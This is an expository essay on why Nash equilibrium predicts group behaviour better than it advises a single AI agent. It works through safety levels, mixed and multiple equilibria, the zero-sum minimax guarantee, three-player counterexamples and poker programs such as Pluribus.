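# The limits of Nash equilibrium for predicting and guiding AI agents

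## Games, strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several parties choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Economists use it to analyse markets and auctions, and AI researchers use it wherever software agents share an environment, from network traffic to populations of large language models.

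The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz observed in *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2002) that most AI research on agents that face other agents relied on equilibrium analysis to predict behaviour. This analysis gives the agent being designed no guarantee of how well it will do. For example, if an agent routes a user's messages through a network, equilibrium analysis can identify the traffic patterns that may emerge among all the users. But if the agent plays its part in one of those patterns and the other agents do not play theirs, because they fail or reason poorly, it may do badly. Tennenholtz wanted a way to choose actions that would secure a decent payoff "without relying on other agents' rationality". In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), Tennenholtz still described the literature on how a single agent should choose its action as "almost empty".

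### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players may be people, firms or programs. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. It has to reflect everything the player cares about, including fairness to others if the player values it.

In a small congestion problem from Tennenholtz's 2008 paper, two agents must each pick one of two service providers, such as communication lines. The fast line is worth 6 to an agent that has it to itself, and the slow line is worth 4. If both agents pick the same line, its speed halves and so does each agent's payoff. A payoff matrix shows the four possible outcomes, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

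| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

An agent playing a pure strategy always picks the same action, while one playing a mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as a tax inspector might when choosing whom to audit. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If agent 2 picks the fast line with probability 0.8, agent 1's expected payoff from picking it too is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6.

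A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. In the usual notation, sᵢ stands for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the other players' strategies, and Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for player i's expected payoff when everyone plays these strategies.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Formally, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ,

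Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Because s₋ᵢ is the same on both sides, the inequality compares player i's payoffs only when everyone else plays exactly as the profile specifies. It places no limit on how badly player i may do if anyone else deviates, which is the source of most of the problems with using equilibrium as advice.

The congestion game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which the agents take different lines. If agent 2 picks the fast line, agent 1 earns 3 by joining it and 4 by taking the slow line, so slow is the best response. If agent 2 picks the slow line, agent 1 earns 6 on the fast line and 2 on the slow one, so fast is the best response. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for agent 2. When both agents pick the same line, either would gain by switching alone.

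The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. An agent will randomise only if both actions give it the same expected payoff; otherwise it would always take the better one. Let q be the probability that agent 2 picks the fast line. Agent 1 then expects 3q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 3q from the fast line and 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q from the slow line. These are equal when q = 4/5. By symmetry, agent 1 must also pick the fast line with probability 4/5, and each agent expects 3.6.

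Agent 1's payoffs determine agent 2's probability, because that probability must leave agent 1 indifferent. Agent 1 would therefore earn 3.6 with any strategy, so its own payoffs give it no reason to choose 4/5 in particular. It has to mix in that proportion only to keep agent 2 indifferent as well.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. One profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash considered the mapping from each profile to the set of profiles that counter it, and showed that these sets are convex and that the mapping's graph is closed. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one profile belongs to the set it is mapped to,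 and so counters itself. Nash's theorem does not single out one equilibrium when a game has several, as the congestion game does.

### The safety level

A designer who does not know what the other agents will do can ask for something else, namely the highest expected payoff that a player can secure whatever the others do. This is the player's safety level:

vᵢ = max over sᵢ of [ min over a₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(sᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ].

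For each strategy sᵢ, the formula takes the lowest payoff player i can get against any combination of the others' actions a₋ᵢ. Player i then chooses the strategy for which this worst-case payoff is highest. Game theorists call this a safety-level or maximin strategy. Only the others' pure actions need to be checked, because a random mixture of them yields an average of their payoffs, which is never below the lowest one.

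In the congestion game, suppose agent 1 picks the fast line with probability r. Its expected payoff is 3r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − r if agent 2 is on the fast line, and 6r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 4r if agent 2 is on the slow one. The first payoff falls as r grows and the second rises, so the lower of the two is greatest when they are equal, at r = 2/5. Agent 1 can therefore guarantee itself an expected payoff of 3.6, whatever agent 2 does. This equals its payoff in the mixed equilibrium, and Tennenholtz proved that the same equality holds for a whole class of games. However, the strategy is not part of any of the game's three equilibria.

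### Dominant strategies, and games that differ in kind

A strategy is dominant if it is a best response to everything the others could do. The congestion game has no dominant strategy, since the better line depends on where the other agent goes. The AI textbook chapter *Reasoning with Imperfect Information* gives a simple example of a game that does have one, in which two strangers on a game show each choose to either take $100 or give $1,000 to the other. Taking leaves a player $100 better off whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take and each goes home with $100, even though each would have had $1,000 if both had given.

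This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the Rand Corporation in January 1950. According to *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004), Dresher and Flood meant to show that equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well, and players in that experiment and many later ones did often manage some cooperation. The game also shows that an equilibrium, though stable, need not be a good outcome.

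How useful an equilibrium is depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A penalty kick is a fair example, since whatever raises the chance of a goal helps the kicker and hurts the goalkeeper by the same amount. The earlier equilibrium theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern was largely limited to two-player zero-sum games. These games are the main exception to Tennenholtz's complaint, because in them an equilibrium strategy also secures the safety level. Nash extended the theory to general-sum games, where interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. In the two-lines example, both agents want the fast line but neither wants to share it. Nash already noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, whereas in general they need not. With the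 two lines, agent 1 gets 6, 4 or 3.6 depending on which equilibrium comes about.

Repeated play also makes strategies more complex. In a one-shot game, a strategy is a choice of action, possibly a random one. In a repeated game, it is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of play, and the number of such rules grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Two players with two actions each who meet three times can face 21 histories, counting the empty one at the start, so each player has 2²¹, or about two million, pure strategies.

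A strategy that is dominant in a single round can earn less than another when the game is repeated. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) give an example in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* The first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. Down earns the first player 2 against Left and 4 against Right, while Up earns 1 and 3, so in a single round Down is better by 1 whatever the second player does. But the second player prefers Left when facing Down and Right when facing Up. If the first player keeps choosing Down, an attentive opponent will settle on Left, and the first player will earn 2 a round. If the first player keeps choosing Up, the opponent may learn to answer with Right, which earns the first player 3 a round. A single-round analysis leaves out this effect of the first player's choices on what the opponent learns to do.

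### Forecasting, designing and instructing

People put equilibria to at least three uses, and the arguments that support one of them do not carry over to the others.

One use of Nash equilibrium is to forecast what a group of players will do. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, points out that it is the only concept consistent with players who both maximise their expected payoffs and correctly foresee what the others will do, and that it has predicted behaviour well when people have had enough experience of a game. Tennenholtz likewise called it "still the most powerful concept for action prediction in multi-agent systems". Researchers also compare behaviour they have already observed with equilibrium. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) measures how far language-model agents follow a game's incentives by checking whether their joint actions form an equilibrium.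 It states explicitly that the check is not meant to judge whether the agents' behaviour is optimal or desirable.

A second use of Nash equilibrium is designing rules for others to play under. Here the analyst chooses the game, which Maskin says removes much of the difficulty, because the players can know exactly which game they are in and the designer can often pick rules that leave only one equilibrium or give players a dominant strategy. The clearing house that matches American medical graduates to hospital posts works this way. Holt and Roth say its rules let advisers tell applicants with confidence that listing their true preferences is in their best interest.

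Forecasting and design often go together. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models LLM agents that run social media accounts and choose how much weight to give the opinions of each group in the human population. An agent's payoff rises with the size of its audience and falls if it contradicts itself or resembles the other accounts. At equilibrium, there can be a group that every agent ignores entirely. A platform could use the model to work out how to change the incentives, for instance through its ranking rules, so that no group drops out. The forecast and the redesign both concern the whole population and don't protect the operator of an individual account.

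The third use, and the one Tennenholtz had in mind, is instructing a single agent. A well-known argument holds that sound advice must be an equilibrium. If an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, then, as Holt and Roth put it, at least one player would do better to ignore it while the others comply. The argument is correct, but it assumes that the adviser speaks to all the players and that the others obey, whereas the designer of one agent instructs only that agent. Suppose agent 1's designer notices that "agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow" is an equilibrium of the congestion game and tells agent 1 to take the fast line. If agent 2's designer has noticed the mirror-image equilibrium and tells agent 2 to do the same, both agents follow an equilibrium strategy and both get 3, less than the 3.6 that either could have secured alone. A forecast that such agents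 will mostly end up on separate lines might still be accurate over many encounters, but it would not help an agent that has to choose now. For Tennenholtz, an equilibrium strategy is justified only if the other agents are committed to one specific profile, which is far too much to assume about them.

A player is easiest to advise in a game with a dominant strategy, because the best choice doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Maskin's example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the item is worth to them should bid exactly that. Their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding higher can only add wins at a loss, and bidding lower can only give up profitable wins. Tennenholtz accepted that an equilibrium in dominant strategies makes good advice, but added that such cases "rarely exist".

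Even then, the designer has to be clear about who the player is. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that each instruct many clients, who then meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Each client loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect; a lone cooperator loses 5 and a lone defector loses nothing. Defecting is therefore dominant for any single client. Yet if one system advises 90 per cent of the clients on each side and a rival advises the rest, then in the only equilibrium between the two systems, the large one tells all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large system's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small one's lose 0.4, though any single client of the large system would lose less by defecting.

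## What an equilibrium strategy guarantees to the player who follows it

The equilibrium condition holds the other players' strategies fixed, so it places no limit on how little an equilibrium strategy can earn if another player deviates. Suppose player 1 picks a row of a payoff matrix, player 2 picks a column, and one cell is a pure-strategy equilibrium. For player 1, the condition requires only that the payoff in that cell be at least as high as the others in its column. If player 1's payoffs in the rest of the row were lowered to minus a million, the cell would still be an equilibrium.

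Player 1 chooses only the row, however, and player 2 chooses the column. To count on the equilibrium payoff, player 1 must therefore assume that player 2 will choose the equilibrium column. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, argues similarly that being part of an equilibrium does not make a strategy a good decision. The player still has to work out what the strategy would earn if the others acted differently, and compare that with its other options.

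The definition of equilibrium does not guarantee that player 2 will play the equilibrium column. Player 2 has no incentive to leave that column, but may do equally well with another. Player 2 may also have a different equilibrium in mind or make a mistake. In any of these cases, player 1 can end up with a much lower payoff.

### Deviations that cost the other player nothing

Tennenholtz took up a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann had presented in 1985:

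| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Player 1: bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one of the players would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If player 2 picks left with probability q, player 1 is indifferent when 2q + 4(1 − q) = 6q, which gives q = 1/2. If player 1 picks top with probability p, player 2 is indifferent when 6p = 2p + 4(1 − p), which gives p = 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is then 3.

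Suppose player 1 plays each action half the time, as the equilibrium prescribes, but player 2 always picks right. Player 2 still expects 3, the average of 2 and 4, and so loses nothing. Player 1 expects 2, the average of 4 and 0, but would have expected 4 if player 2 had always picked left. Player 1's payoff therefore depends on a choice that makes no difference to player 2, who might choose out of habit or, if it is a program, take whichever action comes last in a list.

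Player 1 could have avoided the risk. Picking top with probability p earns 6 − 4p against left and 4p against right, and these are equal at p = 3/4. Playing top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4 guarantees an expected payoff of 3 whatever player 2 does, while the equilibrium strategy earns 3 only if player 2 cooperates. This mix is not part of the equilibrium, and game theorists have disagreed about whether player 1 should play it anyway.

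All mixed equilibria share this weakness. A player who randomises in equilibrium can drop any action from the mixture without lowering its own payoff, as long as the others keep to their strategies. In the congestion game, if one agent follows the mixed equilibrium and the other always takes the fast line, the second still gets the equilibrium payoff of 3.6, but the first agent's payoff falls to 3.2.

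### Players who follow different equilibria

Two agents in the congestion game who each followed their favourite equilibrium ended up on the same line with 3 each. In other games such a mismatch costs them everything. One of Tennenholtz's examples is a vote in which two agents decide which of them will lead a task. If they disagree, the task has no leader and both get 0. Suppose each agent prefers to lead:

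| | Agent 2 votes for agent 1 | Agent 2 votes for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 votes for agent 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 votes for agent 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In this game, two agents each vote for one of the two. If they agree, the agent they chose gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they disagree, both get 0. Both unanimous votes are equilibria, but if each agent follows the equilibrium it prefers, each votes for itself and both get 0. Agent 1 can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 2/3 by voting for itself with probability 1/3. Its expected payoff is then 1/3 × 2 if agent 2 votes for agent 1, and 2/3 × 1 if agent 2 votes for agent 2. Agent 2 can do the same with the roles reversed. The game's mixed equilibrium also gives each agent an expected payoff of 2/3, but in it each agent votes for itself with probability 2/3. If agent 1 followed this strategy and agent 2 always voted for itself,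 agent 1's expected payoff would be only 1/3.

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can lose heavily if the other player follows a different equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers meet at a crossroads. A driver who stops gets 0, and one who goes while the other stops gains a little. If both go, they crash, and each loses a hundred times that gain. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go while the other stops. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which they themselves go, they crash, although either could have secured 0 by stopping.

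A game may even have infinitely many equilibria. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but the arrangement can be rotated to any angle. Players who each work out an equilibrium independently are unlikely to end up evenly spaced, even if they all calculate correctly, because they lack something, such as a convention or a message, that would lead them to the same equilibrium.

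### Rare mistakes

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. One version has these payoffs:

| | Partner: stag | Partner: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Player: hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both hunters. A hunter who switches away from the stag while the other stays loses 1, so neither is indifferent between staying and switching. Suppose they have settled on this equilibrium, so there is no risk that they aim for different ones. The partner may still fail to turn up with some small probability ε, because a message got lost or a program crashed.

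Now replace the lone stag hunter's payoff of 0 with −M, where M can be as large as one likes. The stag equilibrium survives any M, because the equilibrium condition compares only 9 with 8. The player's expected payoffs are

stag: 9(1 − ε) − Mε

hare: 8(1 − ε) + 7ε = 8 − ε.

Stag is at least as good as hare when ε ≤ 1/(M + 8). The player can therefore tolerate a partner who fails one time in eight when M = 0, one time in a hundred when M = 92, and one time in a thousand when M = 992. If M is 1,000 and the partner fails once in a hundred hunts, hunting stag earns −1.09 on average and hunting hare earns 7.99.

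Whether a profile is an equilibrium does not depend on M, so a designer who checks only for equilibrium cannot tell whether a lone hunter risks a wasted afternoon or death. Tennenholtz had such failures in mind when he called it "quite dangerous" for an agent to adopt an equilibrium strategy.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, offer a way to measure the exposure. They define a player's vulnerability in a profile s as

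Vulᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − min over s′₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ),

the difference between what the player expects in the profile and what the same strategy would earn against the most harmful behaviour by the others. It is 1 for player 1 in Aumann's game, 2 for an agent that votes for itself in the expectation of leading, and 9 + M for a stag hunter. The minimum need not range over everything the others could do. A designer who has reason to rule out some behaviour can restrict it, for example to strategies that other agents might have learned by training against copies of themselves.

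### The exception: two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy carries a guarantee. Let u(s, t) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 plays s and player 2 plays t, so player 2's expected payoff is −u(s, t). Let (s\*, t\*) be an equilibrium, with u(s\*, t\*) = w.

1. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving t\*. Because player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, u(s\*, t) ≥ w for every t. Player 1 therefore secures at least w by playing s\*.
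2. Player 1 cannot gain by leaving s\*, so u(s, t\*) ≤ w for every s. No strategy can secure more than w for player 1, because player 2 might play t\*.

It follows that w is player 1's safety level and that s\* secures it. The same reasoning with the roles reversed shows that player 2's safety level is −w and that t\* secures it. In symbols,

max over s of [ min over t of u(s, t) ] = min over t of [ max over s of u(s, t) ] = w.

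This is the minimax theorem, and w is called the value of the game. The proof here relies on Nash's result that an equilibrium exists, but John von Neumann proved the theorem in 1928, long before Nash. Schmid quotes von Neumann's later remark that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. Let (s′, t′) be a second equilibrium. It must give player 1 the same payoff w, because player 1 has only one safety level. If player 1 plays s\* and player 2 plays t′, then u(s\*, t′) = w, because s\* guarantees player 1 at least w and t′ limits player 1 to at most w. These two bounds also mean that neither player can gain by switching, so (s\*, t′) is also an equilibrium. Two players who pick different equilibria therefore get the same payoffs as if they had picked the same one.

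Step 2 of the proof holds in any game, so a player always gets at least its safety level when everyone follows the equilibrium. Step 1 requires the players' interests to be exactly opposed. In Aumann's game, player 2 could hurt player 1 without lowering its own payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, any departure from t\* that hurt player 1 would raise player 2's payoff by the same amount, so t\* would not have been a best response. Player 2's mistakes can therefore only help player 1 or make no difference.

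Researchers use the guarantee to grade strategies that only approximate an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of the safety level. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is zero for equilibrium strategies and no others. Brown and Sandholm note that the programs that surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate an equilibrium. A player with an exact equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each seat.

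But a program that trained by playing itself may not have found an equilibrium strategy, and without one it lacks the guarantee. By 2019, people had learned to beat programs that had earlier defeated top players at the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the programs' training methods were not certain to reach an equilibrium.

### Not losing and winning

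In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each action with probability 1/3. This wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent does, so it earns 0 on average. It earns 0 even against someone who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. In general, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game profits from an opponent's error only if the opponent uses an action that is not a best response to the equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in rock-paper-scissors, where every action is a best response to the equilibrium strategy.

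Shoham and colleagues ask whether someone entering a rock-paper-scissors tournament should play the equilibrium strategy, and answer that such a player would not win. Their example is a championship held in Toronto in October 2005, with 495 entrants. The winner, a local lawyer, claimed to read opponents' minds and to plan no throws before meeting them. An equilibrium player would have an even chance in each match, and so about a 1 in 500 chance of winning a nine-round knockout of that size, no better than an average entrant's. To have a better chance, a player has to beat weak opponents more than half the time.

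Shoham and colleagues acknowledge that the example is partly a joke, and the matches were short. They expect that two players would gradually approach the equilibrium if they played for long enough, especially if they were programs, which can randomise easily. Rock-paper-scissors is also an extreme case. Brown and Sandholm note that in a richer game such as poker, even working out how to tie with an equilibrium player can be difficult, and opponents who choose badly do lose to one. A player can win more by adapting to an opponent's weaknesses, but doing so usually makes that player exploitable too.

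### Three or more players

The guarantee disappears when a third player joins, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays anything. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because each player gets 0 and would lose 2 by switching alone. But if the other two both choose tails, the player who stays with heads loses 2 and they gain 1 each. Equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single player, and here two players profit by deviating together. They need not have conspired, because everyone choosing tails is also an equilibrium and they may have been following that one.

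The highest expected payoff a player can guarantee in this game is −1, although the expected payoff at equilibrium is 0. A player who chooses heads with probability p expects −2(1 − p) if the other two both choose heads, −2p if they both choose tails, and 1 if they split. The player's worst case is least bad at p = 1/2, where it is −1. The equality in the minimax theorem also fails, because if the other two had to fix their probabilities first, each randomising independently, the player could always find a reply with an expected payoff of at least 0.

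The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to three-player zero-sum games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) explains that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when you add a bystander who has no choices and pays out whatever the other two receive. Adding this bystander to Aumann's game leaves player 1 as exposed as before.

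MacQueen and Wright looked for the game structure that would restore the guarantee. They first show that it is not enough for a game to break up into separate two-player zero-sum games between pairs of players. In their example, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. Defending always gives player 0 a payoff of zero, while relaxing loses an amount β for each attacker. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. If both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses 2β, when it would have lost nothing by defending.

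An equilibrium strategy again limits a player's losses if every equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each pair's game. Suppose a player's opponent in a pair could gain at most γ by deviating. Because the pair's game is zero-sum, the player can lose at most γ to that opponent, and so at most kγ to k opponents. In the example, γ is β and k is 2, which gives the loss of 2β. MacQueen and Wright prove that a version of this bound still holds for games that only approximately have this structure.

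### Pluribus and later work

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. With six players, their method was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy would not have been guaranteed to do well. They therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently rather than to reach any particular game-theoretic solution.

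Pluribus first computed a strategy for the whole game, its "blueprint", by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single server. During a match, it searched for a better strategy for the situation it had reached. The search allowed every player still in the hand to continue with the blueprint or with a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. This gave Pluribus some protection against opponents who departed from the blueprint, but only if they departed in one of those three ways. It did not adapt to the habits of particular opponents.

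In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant in Brown and Sandholm's one-sided tests.

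These figures include a correction for luck. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that without the correction, Pluribus had a net loss to its human opponents. This is weak evidence against the program, because luck can easily outweigh skill over 10,000 hands of poker. Schmid, who helped to develop the correction, describes it as provably unbiased. Even with the correction, a two-sided 95 per cent interval around the first result would run from about −1 to 97. The professionals also had little opportunity to act together against the program, which is what causes the losses in the game with heads and tails, because they played under aliases and did not know who else was at the table.

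An equilibrium agent had already done well in a much smaller game, three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a four-card deck and there is a single round of betting. Ganzfried and colleagues used an exact equilibrium strategy. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and they chose one that prior work had singled out for its worst-case payoff when the other players follow other equilibria from the same family. It came first against ten programs from a class project, with a total score of 2.81 to the runner-up's 2.54. The competition was uneven, with the weakest program scoring below −9, and Ganzfried and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other games.

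MacQueen and Wright think poker itself may be part of the explanation. Their experiments on Leduc poker, another small variant, suggest that training by self-play leads to a region of the game that closely resembles a set of stable two-player zero-sum contests, where their guarantee would roughly apply. Self-play can work less well in other games. They cite DORA, a program that trained by self-play on a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players. It played well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like people.

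More recent work has addressed the search that Pluribus carried out during play. In two-player zero-sum games, some methods can refine a blueprint without making it more exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prove the first comparable result for three or more independent players, but it is conditional. They measure a profile by its best-response gap, the most that any single player could gain by deviating from it. After each refinement, their method computes an upper limit on how much the gap may have grown. If the limit is too high, the program rejects the refinement and keeps its blueprint.

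A standard refinement method raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes in 29 per cent of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 2 per cent in three-player Leduc poker. The check blocked every harmful refinement, while still letting the program use 41 per cent of the standard method's refinements in Kuhn and 86 per cent in Leduc. The theorem covers searches that run to the end of the game. Pluribus searched only part of the way ahead, and Li and Huang describe extending the check to such searches as the main open problem.

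Even a small gap would not protect a player whose opponents deviate. When all three players choose heads in the odd-one-out game, the gap is zero because nobody can gain by switching alone, but any of them can lose 2 if the other two switch. Li and Huang distinguish the gap from MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability. The terminology can obscure this difference. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) calls the gap "exploitability", extending a term from two-player zero-sum games. In those games, a profile with no gap secures each player's safety level, but with three or more players, a player can lose heavily even when the gap is zero.

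## What players must know about each other for an equilibrium forecast to hold

Equilibrium may be a good forecast of what a group of players will do even where an equilibrium strategy is poor advice for any one of them, but the forecast also needs a justification. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why any player should assume that the others will play their parts of an equilibrium. In a two-player game, each player has a reason to play its part if it believes that the other will. Aumann remarked that many people would find this "a plain old circular argument".

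If rational players already know what the others will do, each chooses a best response to the others' actual choices, and the result is an equilibrium by definition. But an observer who assumes this has assumed most of what the forecast was meant to establish. Game theorists have therefore studied what follows from weaker assumptions.

### What rationality alone rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what an observer can infer from the players' rationality. A rational player here maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about the others, even if those beliefs are wrong. Bernheim assumed that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

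These assumptions justify deleting strategies in rounds. A rational player uses only strategies that are best responses to some belief about the other players, so the observer can delete the rest. The players can make the same deletions, so they assign zero probability to each other using the deleted strategies. Some of the remaining strategies may be best responses only to beliefs that are now ruled out, and the observer deletes those too. The strategies left when the deletions stop are called rationalizable. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is left.

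In many games, the procedure deletes nothing. In the leadership vote, the agent chosen to lead gets 2 and the other gets 1, but both get 0 if they disagree. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will vote for agent 1 with probability p. Agent 1 then expects 2p from voting for itself and 1 − p from voting for agent 2, so it should vote for itself if p is above 1/3 and for agent 2 if p is below 1/3. Each vote is therefore a best response to some belief, and the same holds for agent 2.

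All four outcomes therefore survive, including the two in which the agents disagree and get nothing. Each agent may vote for itself because it is confident that the other will give way. Agent 1 can explain its confidence by saying that agent 2 expects agent 1 to insist, and that agent 2 thinks agent 1 expects agent 2 to give way. This chain of beliefs can go on forever without attributing an irrational choice to anyone, even though agent 1 is wrong about agent 2.

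Bernheim showed that strategies outside the equilibrium can be rationalizable even when a game has only one equilibrium. In one example, players A and B have four actions each, and in the only equilibrium both choose their second action and get 3. But A's first action is the best response to B's third, B's third to A's third, A's third to B's first, and B's first to A's first. Because this chain returns to its starting point, all four of these actions are rationalizable. If the players use only these actions and outguess each other equally often, each gets 3.5 on average, more than in the equilibrium. Rationalizability rules out only the fourth actions, because no belief justifies B's, and A's makes sense only if B might choose its own fourth action.

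### The Aumann–Brandenburger theorem

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) sets out what players would have to know for equilibrium to follow. Aumann and Brandenburger call the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' actions its conjecture, and they say a player knows something if the player assigns it probability 1. Something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. Common knowledge is much more demanding, because every player must also know that every player knows it, know that every player knows that, and so on without end.

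By the theorem, two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, both conjectures, and that both players are rational. If player 2 thinks player 1 might choose an action, that action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture, because player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture and knows that player 1 is rational. The same is true with the players swapped. Each conjecture can be read as a mixed strategy for the player it describes, and that strategy gives weight only to best responses to the other.

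The equilibrium is in the players' beliefs, and their actions may still clash. In the congestion game, suppose each agent thinks the other will take the fast line with probability 4/5, and each knows that the other thinks so. These beliefs match the mixed equilibrium. Each agent expects 3.6 from either line, so both may rationally take the fast one and get 3. The theorem also does not imply that such agents would take the fast line 4/5 of the time.

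With three or more players, the theorem also needs a common prior, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. Suppose this prior gives positive probability to a situation where each player knows the payoff functions and knows that all the players are rational, and where their conjectures are common knowledge. Then any two players have the same conjecture about a third, and these shared conjectures, one about each player, form a Nash equilibrium.

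Aumann and Brandenburger use an example to show why mutual knowledge of the conjectures is no longer enough. Players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if their choices match, and player 2 wins if they don't. Player 3 can either take a guaranteed 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 independently choose heads half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and player 3 takes the 2.

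But player 3 may think that the other two choices are linked and will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25, so player 3 rationally takes it. In this example, the players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and they mutually know each other's conjectures. They also agree about each player separately, expecting players 1 and 2 each to choose heads or tails with equal probability and player 3 to bet. Those shared conjectures are still not an equilibrium. Equilibrium also fails in a variant where the conjectures are common knowledge but the players have no common prior.

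The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players who know little about each other may reach an equilibrium by accident, or by adjusting to each other over many rounds. If the conditions fail, an observer needs some other reason to expect equilibrium, such as a record of how the same players have behaved.

### Conditions that independently built agents may not meet

Agents from different developers could fail to meet any of these conditions. Each would have to know the other's goals, which the other's developer may keep private. By contrast, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a player can work out a maximin strategy from its own payoffs alone. Each agent would also have to be certain that the other is rational, but software may contain errors and training may leave an agent with poor judgement.

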